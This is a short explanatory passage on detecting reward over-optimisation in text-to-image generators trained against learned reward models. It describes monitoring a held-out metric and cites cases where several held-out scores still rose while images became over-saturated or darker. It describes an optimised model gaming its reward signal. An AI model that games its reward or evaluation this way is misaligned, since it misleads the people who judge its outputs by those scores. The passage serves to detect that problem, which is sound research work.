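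A check that takes fewer resources is to score the outputs with a second metric that played no part in training. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and monitored a separate aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score fell within 25,000 reward queries, which exposed over-optimisation. The check works best if the second metric has different weaknesses from the first. A metric built on the same encoder or trained on the same human ratings may share the first one's weaknesses. Shared ratings are easy to overlook because the caption collections duplicate each other's samples.

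Even a separate metric can fail to detect the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all rose with HPSv2, although the images became over-saturated. UniGenBench also rose with UnifiedReward, even as the images got darker. A fall in a second score is a good reason to stop training and look at the images, but human ratings are still needed even if it rises.
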